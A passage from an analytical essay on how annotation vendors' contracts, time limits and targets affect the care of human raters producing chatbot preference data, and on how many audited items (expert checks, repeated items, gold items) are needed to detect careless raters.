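$$6(1-\rho) - 2 > 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

So the vendor earns more from fast work unless the developer rejects more than a third of the fast comparisons. That threshold is very high, because even a rater who tossed a coin would pick the better answer half the time, and the developer would have to catch two out of every three wrong choices to reach it. The developer could reach it more easily by refusing whole batches after finding faults in a sample. When the vendor has more orders than its raters can fill, the threshold is higher, because the vendor then cares about its margin per hour. Five careful comparisons bring in $10 an hour after wages and ten fast ones bring in $40, so fast work remains more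 profitable until the developer rejects half of it.

If the same developer instead pays $30 for each hour a rater logs, a twelve-minute comparison still costs it $6 and leaves the vendor $2, but a six-minute comparison costs it $3 and leaves the vendor $1. Each extra minute earns the vendor about 17 cents, whether the rater spends it checking an airline's rules or sitting idle. The vendor makes $2,000 on 1,000 comparisons at the slow pace and $1,000 at the fast one, so it has reason to log more hours and put more people on the project.

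Payment per head works similarly. If the developer pays $240 a day for a rater who earns $160, the vendor keeps $80 whether the rater finishes 40 comparisons or 80, and it can earn more only by placing more raters. When a rater reads slowly and finishes 40, the developer gets half as many comparisons for its money. Under both contracts, the developer is therefore more likely than the vendor to ask for speed.

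A time cap on hourly pay shifts the cost of extra time from the vendor to the rater. If the vendor in the $6 example pays for at most six minutes, a comparison costs it at most $2, however long the rater takes. A rater who reads for twelve minutes earns $10 an hour instead of $20, and so has a reason to hurry even if the vendor never asks for speed. Caps also have a legitimate purpose, since a rater on hourly pay can stretch out an easy task, and neither the vendor nor the developer can easily tell whether the extra time was spent checking.

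| Developer pays vendor | Vendor pays rater | Who pays for an extra minute | What raises the vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per accepted item | Per hour | Vendor | Faster work that the developer still accepts |
| Per accepted item | Per task, or per hour up to a cap | Rater | More accepted items |
| Per hour with markup | Per hour | Developer | More hours and more raters |
| Per head | Salary | Developer, who gets fewer items | More raters |

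The contract also affects whom the vendor wants to hire. If the developer pays a fixed $30 an hour for any rater, the vendor keeps $15 when it hires a beginner at $15 and $5 when it hires an experienced rater at $25. If the vendor keeps a share of a bill that rises with the rater's wage, as the reports about Mercor suggest, it earns more from expensive specialists. If the developer pays per accepted item, the rater's speed matters as well as the wage. An experienced rater at $25 an hour who takes eight minutes per comparison costs the vendor $3.33, which is less than the $4 for a $20 rater who takes twelve minutes but more than the $3 for a $15 beginner who also takes twelve.

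### Why counting draws effort away from care

The vendor in the example skimps on care because it is paid for comparisons, not for reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, turned this familiar complaint into a general result about jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks.

In a simple version, a rater divides effort between quantity, $a$, and care, $b$. How tiring the work is depends only on the total, so its cost to the rater is $C(a+b)$. The rater receives a fixed sum $s$, plus $\alpha$ for each unit of quantity and $\beta$ for each unit of care, and chooses $a$ and $b$ to make

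$$s + \alpha a + \beta b - C(a+b)$$

as large as possible. Since a unit of effort is equally tiring wherever it goes, the rater puts all of it where the pay is higher. If nobody can observe care, $\beta$ is zero, and then any positive $\alpha$, however small, draws all the effort into quantity.

With a flat wage, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. The rater won't work especially hard, but most people do some work without extra pay for it, and this rater has no reason to favor quantity over care. An employer who asks for careful reading may well get it. This lets Holmstrom and Milgrom explain fixed wages even in jobs where the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Paying for the measured part of the job would get more of it, but less of another part the employer also needs.

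The all-or-nothing outcome comes from the assumption that one kind of effort replaces the other perfectly. Raters who take some pride in a correct answer would read less carefully under pay per task, but they would not stop taking care altogether. Measuring care well enough to pay for it, or tying pay less closely to quantity, would still be the two remedies.

An hourly wage doesn't by itself set $\alpha$ to zero. If a rater may lose the job for missing a target of ten comparisons an hour, the rater has a strong reason to finish the tenth, even though the hour's pay is the same with nine.

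### Targets in Indian annotation centers

Workers faced targets of this kind throughout the day at two annotation centers in smaller Indian cities and towns, which Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied between June and August 2022. The first author spent 160 hours there over four visits, followed eight teams, and talked with 30 workers and 15 team leads and managers as they worked. Nine longer interviews with senior staff covered hiring and negotiations with clients. The workers labeled road signs, matched products for price comparisons, and corrected the bills of shoppers in stores without checkouts. None of this work involved preference data, so the study is better evidence on how vendors organize work than on how raters judge answers.

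Most clients bought either a volume, such as 50,000 tasks a day, or a headcount. In almost every project, workers recorded their finished tasks in a spreadsheet each hour. A typical announcement from a team lead was that only those who had finished 25 could leave for lunch. The store project had no steady flow of tasks, so the center instead calculated each worker's average handling time and colored it green or red against a baseline it had agreed with the client.

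Managers then scored each worker from 1 to 4 on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". The goodwill score, which seems meant to give weight to what the other two missed, covered matters such as compliance, helping colleagues and unplanned leave, but not how workers handled difficult items. Even the accuracy score could discourage care. When one worker could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, a colleague advised her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. In preference data, the same habit would remove the hardest comparisons from the batch without anyone recording an error.

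Workers stopped to help colleagues all the time, even though the system credited each task to one person. This also contradicts the simplest form of the multitask model, which would predict that nobody helps. Once, three or four workers traced an adult and three children through a shop to check a single bill, each following one child's video. They were employees with targets, so their incentives were probably weaker than those of someone paid only for finished tasks.

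The centers wanted lower speed targets than their clients did. Before starting on a new kind of task, a team tried it for about an hour and proposed its average speed as the target, which the client had to approve. On a mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client insisted on 60 to 70. Meanwhile, senior managers were trying to sell the same clients more staff. One center started with five people on a large corporation's work in 2012 and had more than 1,500 ten years later. The two aims conflicted, because a manager who resisted a higher target risked annoying the client who would decide on the next increase in headcount.

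The wish to sell more staff sometimes led to better checking. On the store project, which had a headcount contract, the client had not ordered any quality control and, according to the manager, was "not that focussed on quality" at the time. The center checked every task anyway at its own expense, reported that 99.5% were correct, and proposed that the client pay for dedicated checkers. Under a price per item, the same checks would only have reduced the center's margin.

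### Cheap beginners and rising targets

In *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), more of the pressure came from the vendors themselves. The researchers interviewed 25 workers in India, most of whom labeled images for self-driving cars, along with ten people who ran or managed annotation projects in several countries and twelve practitioners who used the results. Team leads usually set the daily target from past projects and the client's deadline, or from the average speed of a trial group. Once most workers could reach the target, the firm commonly raised it. One worker's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, and finally 65. Workers also had to redo any items the checkers sent back, on top of meeting the target.

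The workers said that nobody paid them for extra hours. Unpaid hours raise a vendor's margin, as faster reading does. If the $20-an-hour rater in the example works ten hours for eight hours' pay, the real wage is $16 an hour, and a twelve-minute comparison costs the vendor $3.20 instead of $4. The margin on each comparison rises by 80 cents without raters reading less carefully, at least until they get tired.

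One worker said that firms preferred newcomers because they could pay them less, and that her own employer had taken on experienced people only for a two-month project. Some firms also skipped pre-project training to impress a client with fast delivery. Workers who joined halfway through learned by sitting beside someone and watching. An untrained beginner can still meet a target, so a client who looks only at volume won't notice that the firm has saved on pay and training.

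Wang and colleagues describe vendors that employed one checker for every four or five workers and put each batch through three levels of review, after which accuracy was usually around 98%. The vendors measured this accuracy themselves, but it shows that a firm can rush the first pass and still deliver accurate work if it pays for corrections. Whether that is worth doing depends on how hard the item is to check. A checker can see at a glance that a box around a pedestrian is in the wrong place, but to find out that a rater overlooked a false statement in a long answer, the checker has to redo most of the rater's work.

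### Time limits for raters of chatbots

The evidence from Google's raters is closer to preference data. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed workers from Appen and Accenture, some of whom earned as little as $14 an hour. Documents described in the article gave workers as little as three minutes to audit an answer. One Appen worker told the US Congress that the pace could make Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, "faulty" and "dangerous".

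The guidelines asked raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said that judging helpfulness required no rigorous fact check. Three minutes for a question about a dose of medicine may therefore be more reasonable than it sounds. Google added that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If a developer asks for first impressions, a vendor that enforces a short deadline is meeting that request.

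Two years later, the GlobalLogic workers whose interviews Casilli reprints described time limits that had tightened. About six months after one rater started, her timer went from 30 minutes to 15 for tasks with responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two such responses at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, so the cut would have reduced the time left for checking and rating them from 26 minutes to 11, or by almost 60%. She said the cut made her doubt the quality of her work. Another rater was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but within days her team leaders were asking why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

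The same interviews contain slight evidence that a developer's attention can change a vendor's priorities. In May 2024, Google's search summaries advised a user to put glue on pizza. One rater remembered an immediate but brief emphasis on quality afterwards, because Google was "really upset about this". This is one worker's memory, but one would expect a vendor to behave this way if its customer rewards quality only occasionally.

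*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 follow-up interviews, conducted between April and July 2025. Sixty-nine percent had to meet an estimated average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week. The organizers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for American raters in general. The survey also recorded workers' opinions about accuracy and did not measure errors. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, however, so the practice extends well beyond a single company.

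Some of the workers interviewed described a time cap almost exactly like the one in the invented example. A rater at TELUS Digital said that she might have to review a three-hour video in five minutes, and that if she took ten, she would be paid for five. On some projects at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, a task expired after an hour or two and the rater was paid nothing. Time pressure can also replace a person's judgment with a machine's. A GlobalLogic rater said his instructions were to ask Gemini when he didn't know something, to finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on his own research.

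Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure. Two-thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and only 30% were paid for time without work. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, a rater who also waits eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour overall. A vendor that doesn't pay for waiting can keep far more raters on call than it has work for, and so finish batches sooner without paying more in wages.

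That seems to have happened on a project described in 2026 by Bianet, a Turkish news site. A communications specialist working through an unnamed vendor for a leading AI company said that the client drastically cut the time allowed per task and that she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled around the same time. Tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted, and her billed time fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. This is a single anonymous account, and she could not see the contract between the vendor and the client. Unpaid waiting can cost a vendor money later, though. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in task queues.

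### Who sets the limit

How much the vendor distorts the data depends partly on who sets the time limit. A developer that sets the limit knows roughly how long raters spend on its comparisons and has chosen to buy quick ones, perhaps without knowing what it loses. When the vendor sets the limit, the developer may receive six minutes of reading while believing it is paying for twelve.

The client most clearly set the limit in the Indian mapping project, where it wanted 60 to 70 tasks an hour, and in the case of the shortened tasks in Bianet's account. The vendor was most clearly responsible for the rising targets and skipped training that Wang and colleagues describe, although the client's deadline often contributed to those too. It is hard to tell whether Google or its suppliers set the limits on Google's raters. Google told Alba that its suppliers decide on hours, pay and tasks, and that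 Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also denied workers' claims that an automatic system flagged raters for being slow. The GlobalLogic raters heard about their deadlines from their own supervisors, who may have been passing on a target from Google.

Competition between vendors can make it almost meaningless to ask whether the pressure to work fast comes from the developer or the vendor. A worker at Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a meeting with the man in charge of all rating projects for Google. He warned the raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". An organizer quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google may use up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, so it has other firms to turn to. In the $6 example, a vendor whose raters take six minutes could charge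 $4 per comparison and still keep $2, while a vendor whose raters take twelve would earn nothing at that price. The developer can therefore encourage haste without demanding it, simply by choosing the cheaper offer when it can't see why that offer is cheaper.

### Whether experience explains the speed

Vendors and developers can reasonably reply to much of this that people get faster at a job without getting worse at it. If a rater learns to do in six minutes what used to take twelve, the larger margin is a reward for efficiency, and a higher target only reflects what the rater can now do. One client of the Indian centers made a similar argument, pointing to an earlier rate of 100 tasks an hour and suggesting that a slightly different set might go faster.

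Wang and colleagues interviewed one worker who spent two weeks discovering the keyboard shortcuts in his firm's software, which made him much faster. Another learned to look through a whole folder of images before labeling the first, and said this reduced his mistakes. The introductory training covered neither technique, which suggests that a trial with beginners would have underestimated what the same people could do a month later.

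A trial can also overestimate how much workers can produce. A senior manager at the Indian firm's headquarters told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that clients overlooked the difference between doing a task for an hour and doing it all day, every day, because nobody can sustain the same pace. A team lead there treated a slow morning as a warning that the worker would rush to catch up in the afternoon and make errors. A vendor that relies on experience to increase speed should also want experienced workers. The managers in the Indian interviews put the typical stay at 12 to 18 months, and the American survey found a median of one year with the current employer. Workers can learn the shortcuts in a year, but a uniform target also applies to new workers who haven't had time to learn them.

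None of these studies gave the same raters the same items at two speeds and compared the errors, so they can't settle whether working faster causes more errors. The answer probably differs between kinds of work. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians repeats the same movements thousands of times, and practice should help a great deal. A rater of chatbot answers can also get faster by learning the guidelines and the software, but for each answer they still have to read new text and look up new claims, such as the correct dose of a blood pressure medicine.

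## How much an audit can reveal about rater quality

To find out whether a rater still reads both answers, a developer has to look at the rater's choices. An auditor samples the rater's items and compares each choice with a reference, such as an expert's opinion. Even if the auditor is honest despite any incentive to report a good result, the audit can fail because careful and careless raters often make the same choices.

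### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who judges each item carefully with probability η, the annotation quality, and otherwise flips a coin. Careful raters can still disagree. If 70% of people would prefer answer A after reading both answers properly, a careful rater picks A with probability 70%.

No single choice can prove that a rater was careless. Nearly every careful reader would pick A for the power bank question, so a vote for B looks suspicious. Other comparisons are much closer. In one example from the paper, the prompt is about the history of the bed, and both answers run from simple ancient platforms through medieval canopies to modern adjustable beds. If careful readers split evenly between the two answers, their votes look the same as random ones.

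An auditor has to count passes over many items instead. In the model, an audited item passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative the check is. A rater who flips a coin every time passes half the items whatever $c$ is. A rater who is always careful passes all of them if $c$ is 1, but only 65% if $c$ is 0.3. If $c$ is 0, the two raters get the same result and the audit is worthless.

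### Experts, repeated items and gold items

The usual check is to have an expert judge the same comparison and count it as a pass if the two choices agree. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful rater picks A, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. For that item,

$$c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the $c$ of the whole audit is the average over its items. If both probabilities are 0.9, $c$ is 0.64 and a careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If both are 0.6, $c$ falls to 0.04 and a careful rater agrees 52% of the time, hardly more often than a coin would. Close calls do so much damage because the rater's uncertainty multiplies the expert's.

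Real experts often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. If they were all careful, $c$ is about 0.43. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life, so an expert check would be weakest on matters of taste.

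*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes repeated items instead. The rater sees some comparisons twice, and an item passes if the rater makes the same choice both times. Here $c = 1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability that even a careful rater ends up guessing. The audit needs no expert and works even if other people don't share the rater's taste, but it depends on the rater's own taste being stable. Most of the paper's simulations set $\delta$ at 0.02, which makes $c$ 0.98, and the paper's highest value of $\delta$ is 0.20.

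Those values may be optimistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If they were careful throughout, $c$ was only about 0.36. The sample is small, so the 68.0% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer presumably counted as a mismatch. Even so, a $c$ of 0.98 would mean 99% agreement, which is far outside the margin.

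Judgments of similarity gave a better result. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later scored some pairs again with the order reversed. Every second score was within one point of the first. Yet the raters agreed only weakly with one another on overall similarity, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a task like that, repeating items should work much better than checking raters against an expert. But the result may not apply to preferences, and being within one point is a lenient test.

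The third option is the gold item, whose answer is fixed in advance, so $p_e$ is 1 and $c$ becomes $2p - 1$. If 95% of careful raters answer a gold item correctly, its $c$ is 0.9.

### How many items an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful on 80% of items. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of failing the first and a 5% risk of passing the second. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the pass rates of the two raters, the usual normal approximation gives the number of audited items as

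$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)} + \sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}\right)}{q_1 - q_0}\right)^2$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risks. With $c$ at 0.3, the pass rates are 62% and 65%, and the auditor needs about 2,800 items to detect the three-point difference reliably. With $c$ at 0.9, the rates are 86% and 95%, and about 107 items are enough.

| $c$ | Pass rate at η = 0.8 | Pass rate at η = 1 | Items needed |
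|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 65% | about 2,800 |
| 0.43 (the experts on research reports) | 67% | 71% | about 1,250 |
| 0.9 (good gold items) | 86% | 95% | about 107 |

An expert who spends twelve minutes on each comparison would need about 560 hours, or 14 full working weeks, to judge 2,800 of them. The rater would have needed just as long to produce them. The project might well be over before the auditor could reach a verdict on one rater.

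Blatant carelessness is much easier to find. With $c$ still at 0.3, about 115 items are enough to tell a rater who is always careful from one who flips a coin every time. An expert check of ordinary size can therefore identify raters who click at random, but it will miss most of those who skim one item in five.

*How Humans Help LLMs* also works out how well the best possible expert check could do on real data. It gives the auditor an unrealistic advantage, namely the exact probability $p$ for every comparison. For any test on $n$ items, the two error probabilities then add up to at least

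$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

where $D$ measures how different a single choice looks at the two levels of quality. On three of the four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it takes about 100 to 500 items per rater to bring this minimum down to a reasonable level. Most of their comparisons are close calls, which makes $D$ small. The fourth dataset, Skywork, consists mostly of comparisons with a clear winner and needs far fewer.

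These numbers are lower than 2,800 partly because the ideal auditor, unlike one who only counts agreements, knows which items are close and can give them less weight. The formula also gives only a minimum, and a real test may need more.

The paper derived these figures from preference datasets, without auditing any raters. It estimated the probabilities for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork with reward models adjusted to match the recorded choices, and took those for HelpSteer from human scores. The scores in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4 rather than people. The range of 100 to 500 is therefore a rough estimate, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. If a rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week and an expert has to re-judge several hundred of them, the company might as well hire the expert to do the work, though it would then need a way to check the expert.

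A developer may not need a verdict on each rater, though. Because the pass rate rises linearly with η, a batch's pass rate depends on the average η of the people who worked on it. If 200 raters contributed equally to a batch, an auditor with a $c$ of 0.3 could check 14 items from each, or 2,800 in total, and learn whether their average quality is closer to 0.8 or to 1. This wouldn't identify the careless raters, but the developer could decide whether to accept the batch. Judging each rater separately would take about 560,000 checks.

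All of these calculations assume that the auditor knows $c$. A pass rate of 62% fits a rater with η = 0.8 and a check with $c$ = 0.3, but it also fits a perfectly careful rater and a check with $c$ = 0.24. Auditing more items can't distinguish these cases, because the pass rate depends only on the product $c\eta$. The auditor has to measure $c$ separately, for example on raters known to be careful, who are hard to find. Similarly, the 68% for the ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days could be due to carelessness or to changes of mind.

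### A test of gold items

Gold items look like the best option, since they combine a high $c$ with low cost. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that their answers must be certain, or a wrong choice may only reflect a different opinion. It also argues that they must look like ordinary items, or raters will be careful only on the gold items.

The paper uses a reward model to find gold items. The comparisons for which the model's predicted probability is furthest from 50% become candidates, and experts can then discard unsuitable ones. Among the 10% of items with the most certain predictions, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. The paper recommends using a few tens of gold items, perhaps up to a hundred, because raters can game a small set.

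Its experiment used far fewer. The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and gave each of them nine comparisons about safety, two of which were gold. For 45 of them, the gold items looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone knew there was a check and that passing it would earn a bonus worth half the base pay. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven items, counting a choice as correct if it matched the one in the original dataset.

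| Version of the gold items | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who failed a gold item were also less accurate elsewhere, so the gold items did measure something about their work. The evidence that disguised items do this better is weak. The accuracy gap between people who failed and people who passed differs by about four points between the two versions, and chance could easily produce that with 45 people per version and seven items each. The instructions may also have confused careful people. The task was to choose the safer answer, but one instruction was to pick a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex.

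Two items are also too few to judge an individual. In the model, a rater with η = 0.8 passes a perfect gold item 90% of the time and so passes both 81% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin passes both 25% of the time.

The seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed a way to score them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether raters' results on gold items predict how they handle close calls, which are what make expert checks expensive.

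### Careless raters who do not flip coins

The model assumes that a careless rater chooses at random, but following a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer, takes no more effort. A rater who does this makes the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated, and so passes every repeated item. A careful rater with a $\delta$ of 0.1 passes only 95%, and so would score lower on the audit than one who never reads the answers. Swapping the order of the answers the second time catches raters who always pick the one on the left, but not those who always pick the longer one.

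An expert check does slightly better against this rule. If the expert prefers the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, the rater who counts words passes 60% of the items, and with $c$ at 0.3 the auditor would conclude that this rater is careful about two-thirds of the time. The auditor could find the rule by checking whether the rater always picks the longer answer, since a careful rater sometimes prefers the shorter one, but this only works for rules the auditor thinks to check.

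Skimming creates a similar problem for gold items. A rater who skims two answers about cyberbullying will still notice that one of them explains how to do it. Suppose careful reading gives the right answer to a gold item 95% of the time and skimming gives it 85% of the time, instead of the model's 50%. A rater who skims one item in five then passes 93% of gold items, compared with 95% for a careful rater. The auditor needs about 1,500 gold items to see that difference, instead of 107. Items with obvious answers are therefore better at catching random clicks than skimming. To catch skimmers, the right answer to a gold item has to be certain but clear only after careful reading, as when a friendly, well-written response contains one false sentence about batteries. Reward models may be poor at finding such items.

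Raters can also let a chatbot choose. The GlobalLogic rater who was told to ask Gemini when unsure was already doing something close to this. A chatbot will often give the same answer twice, so a rater who copies it should do well on repeated items. The rater should also do well on gold items that a reward model selected, since those comparisons are the easiest for machines. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models raters who may rely on AI help. In its scheme, each item the company sends to a person has a fixed probability of becoming a test, which the paper calls a sentinel task. Because any item can be a test, raters can't recognize one by its appearance. But the test only detects copying if the chatbot gets some of the sentinel items wrong.

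### Why agreement is not validity

Each of these checks measures whether two judgments agree, but a developer wants to know whether the judgments record what it meant to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that the field treats agreement as though it showed that the judgments measure what was intended. Raters can agree because they all misread the guidelines in the same way. If everyone on a project believes that friendliness matters more than accuracy, they will all pick answer B for the power bank, and they will pick it again when they see the item again. An expert who learned the guidelines in the same training session would also approve their answers.

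Harvey and colleagues distinguish five problems that can all look like wrong answers. An error means the rater didn't follow the instructions. Ambiguity means the instructions don't settle the answer, for example because they don't specify whether one false sentence outweighs a pleasant tone. Impossibility means the item lacks the information needed to answer. Subjectivity means the answer depends on the rater's values or taste. An identity problem means the wrong kind of rater made the judgment, as when a chatbot fills in a survey of human preferences.

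Only errors correspond to a low η. Ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity lower $c$ by making careful raters disagree, and an auditor who assumes a fixed $c$ will mistake that disagreement for carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others that found managers often make this mistake. When agreement was low, managers rejected many annotators' work and didn't pay them, although such widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or impossible items. A rater's identity is even harder to check, because a chatbot can make the same choice as a person.

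Giving raters some items twice helps an auditor interpret their agreement rate. If raters contradict each other but stick to their own earlier choices, they probably have different tastes. If they also contradict themselves, they may be guessing or unable to decide. Few researchers collect the data for this comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. One interviewee, asked about the practice, replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

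Two interviewees who used gold labels added that an unrepresentative set will systematically miss problems. For example, gold items about obvious dangers can't show whether raters look up airline rules. Nearly all of the ten interviewees also looked over some annotations to see whether they seemed right, but kept no record of what they found. The ten were researchers in North America, several of them in law or education, so the interviews may not describe how vendors work. A vendor with its own reviewers may well check more often, but it still needs to know which of the five sources of trouble it has found.

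### Pay that depends on an audit

An audit can also affect how carefully people work, if their pay depends on it. The company in *How Humans Help LLMs* chooses between two simple contracts. Under the bonus contract, the rater receives a base wage and a fixed bonus if enough audited items pass. Under the linear contract, pay rises by the same amount with every pass. The paper compares what the company gains from each with an ideal case in which it could observe η itself. As the number of audited items $n$ grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

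$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \;\text{ for a bonus,} \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \;\text{ for linear pay,} \qquad \text{with } I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta_*^2}$$

Here $\eta_*$ is the quality the company would choose in the ideal case, and $I$, the Fisher information, measures how much one audited item reveals about η. If the company audits 400 items instead of 100, the shortfall drops to a quarter of its size under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. The paper proves that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay.

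The check matters even more than the contract. When $\eta_*$ = 0.9, $I$ is about 0.1 for a check with $c$ = 0.3 and about 2.4 for one with $c$ = 0.9. Under linear pay, the company would need roughly 24 times as many items with the weaker check to get as close to the ideal.

The gap exists because raters dislike risk. A careful rater can fail an audit through bad luck, and the company has to pay extra to make up for that. Luck averages out under linear pay as the sample grows, but more of it remains under a bonus. A larger sample makes the audit more precise, so a rater who was comfortably above the threshold can take a little less care and still expect the bonus. The rater therefore ends up close enough to the threshold to miss it occasionally. The paper on gold items proves the same rate for bonuses in a broader class of audits. It also gives a reason to use a bonus: a threshold lets the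 company keep the rater near a chosen level of care, which linear pay does not guarantee.

These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how large it is in dollars. A simulation in *How Humans Help LLMs* gives an idea of the size, though its costs and benefits are invented. The company audits 100 repeated items per round with $c$ at 0.98 and picks from 30 bonus contracts. Under the best contract, the rater's η is about 0.82, compared with an ideal of 0.94, and the company's payoff is about 5% below the ideal. The company has to experiment to find that contract. In the last 200 of 1,500 rounds, it earns 99.6% of the best contract's payoff if it keeps trying alternatives, but 88.6% if it tries each contract once and keeps the apparent winner. If a round lasted a week, the experiment would take 29 years with one rater, so the company would have to run it on many similar raters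 at once.

The contract results are harder to apply to annotation vendors than the formula for the pass rate, which describes what an audit can measure and holds no matter who pays the rater. The contracts work because the company pays the rater directly, so a failed audit costs the rater money. If a vendor pays the raters instead, the developer can audit 10,000 comparisons without giving any rater a financial reason to read more carefully, unless the subcontract passes the loss on to the raters.

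In one respect, the vendor may be easier to pay than the rater, because it may be more willing to bear risk. The paper shows that if whoever is paid doesn't mind risk, linear pay achieves the ideal with any number of audited items. Only the average payment then matters, so the company can make up for a weak check by raising the reward per pass, three times as high for $c$ = 0.3 as for $c$ = 0.9. A rater on $20 an hour is unlikely to accept pay that depends so much on luck. A large vendor might accept it, but would then have to find its own way to make raters careful.

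## What a vendor gains by finding or overlooking bad work

A vendor usually learns about bad work before the developer does. It can pay someone to redo the work or deliver it as is, and on some platforms it can also refuse to pay the rater. Suppose again that a developer pays $6 for each accepted comparison, but that the vendor now pays its raters $4 per comparison instead of by the hour.

| The comparison is | The vendor | The vendor ends up with |
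|---|---|---|
| Bad | pays a second rater to redo it | –$2 |
| Bad | pays a second rater and not the first | $2 |
| Bad | delivers it, and the developer doesn't notice | $2 |
| Bad | delivers it, and the developer refuses it | –$4, and perhaps fewer orders |
| Good | delivers it and pays the rater | $2 |
| Good | rejects it, pays nobody and discards it | $0 |
| Good | rejects it, pays nobody and delivers it anyway | $6 |
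| Good, but the developer has cancelled the order | pays the rater | –$4 |
| Good, but the developer has cancelled the order | rejects it and pays nobody | $0 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the developer catches a bad comparison, and $L$ what each catch costs the vendor on average, counting both the refused $6 and any lost business. Delivering a bad comparison then earns the vendor $2 - qL$ on average, while redoing it at the vendor's own expense earns –$2. The vendor does better to redo it only if

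$$qL > 4$$

If the developer catches one bad comparison in ten, each catch has to cost the vendor more than $40.

This assumes that the vendor already knows which comparison is bad. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes, or $2, to check one comparison, and one in five is bad. Finding each bad one then costs another $10, so the condition becomes $qL > 14$, and each catch has to cost the vendor more than $140. If a catch costs between $40 and $140, the vendor will repair faults it happens to see but won't look for them. Deadlines further discourage repairs. If redoing 200 comparisons makes a batch late and the contract deducts $500 for lateness, each repair costs $2.50 more, and the lower threshold rises from $40 to $65.

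A vendor that doesn't have to pay for bad work can use the $4 it would have paid the first rater to pay a second. It then has no reason to leave a known fault alone, and the threshold for looking for faults falls from $140 to $100. This is an argument for paying only for accepted work. But the same rule can make it profitable to reject good work, either because the vendor can deliver the rejected work anyway or because the developer has stopped buying and the vendor would otherwise owe raters for work it can't sell. While the developer is still buying, a vendor that discards what it rejects loses a $2 margin on each piece of good work it rejects, so it has no reason to do so.

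### Spam on Google's Bulba project

The best-documented case of a vendor struggling with bad work is Scale AI's. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a mid-2025 investigation of Scale's "Bulba Experts" program by the business magazine Inc., based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. The program, which was supposed to employ authorities in the relevant fields, helped train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Bulba was apparently a code name for Bard.

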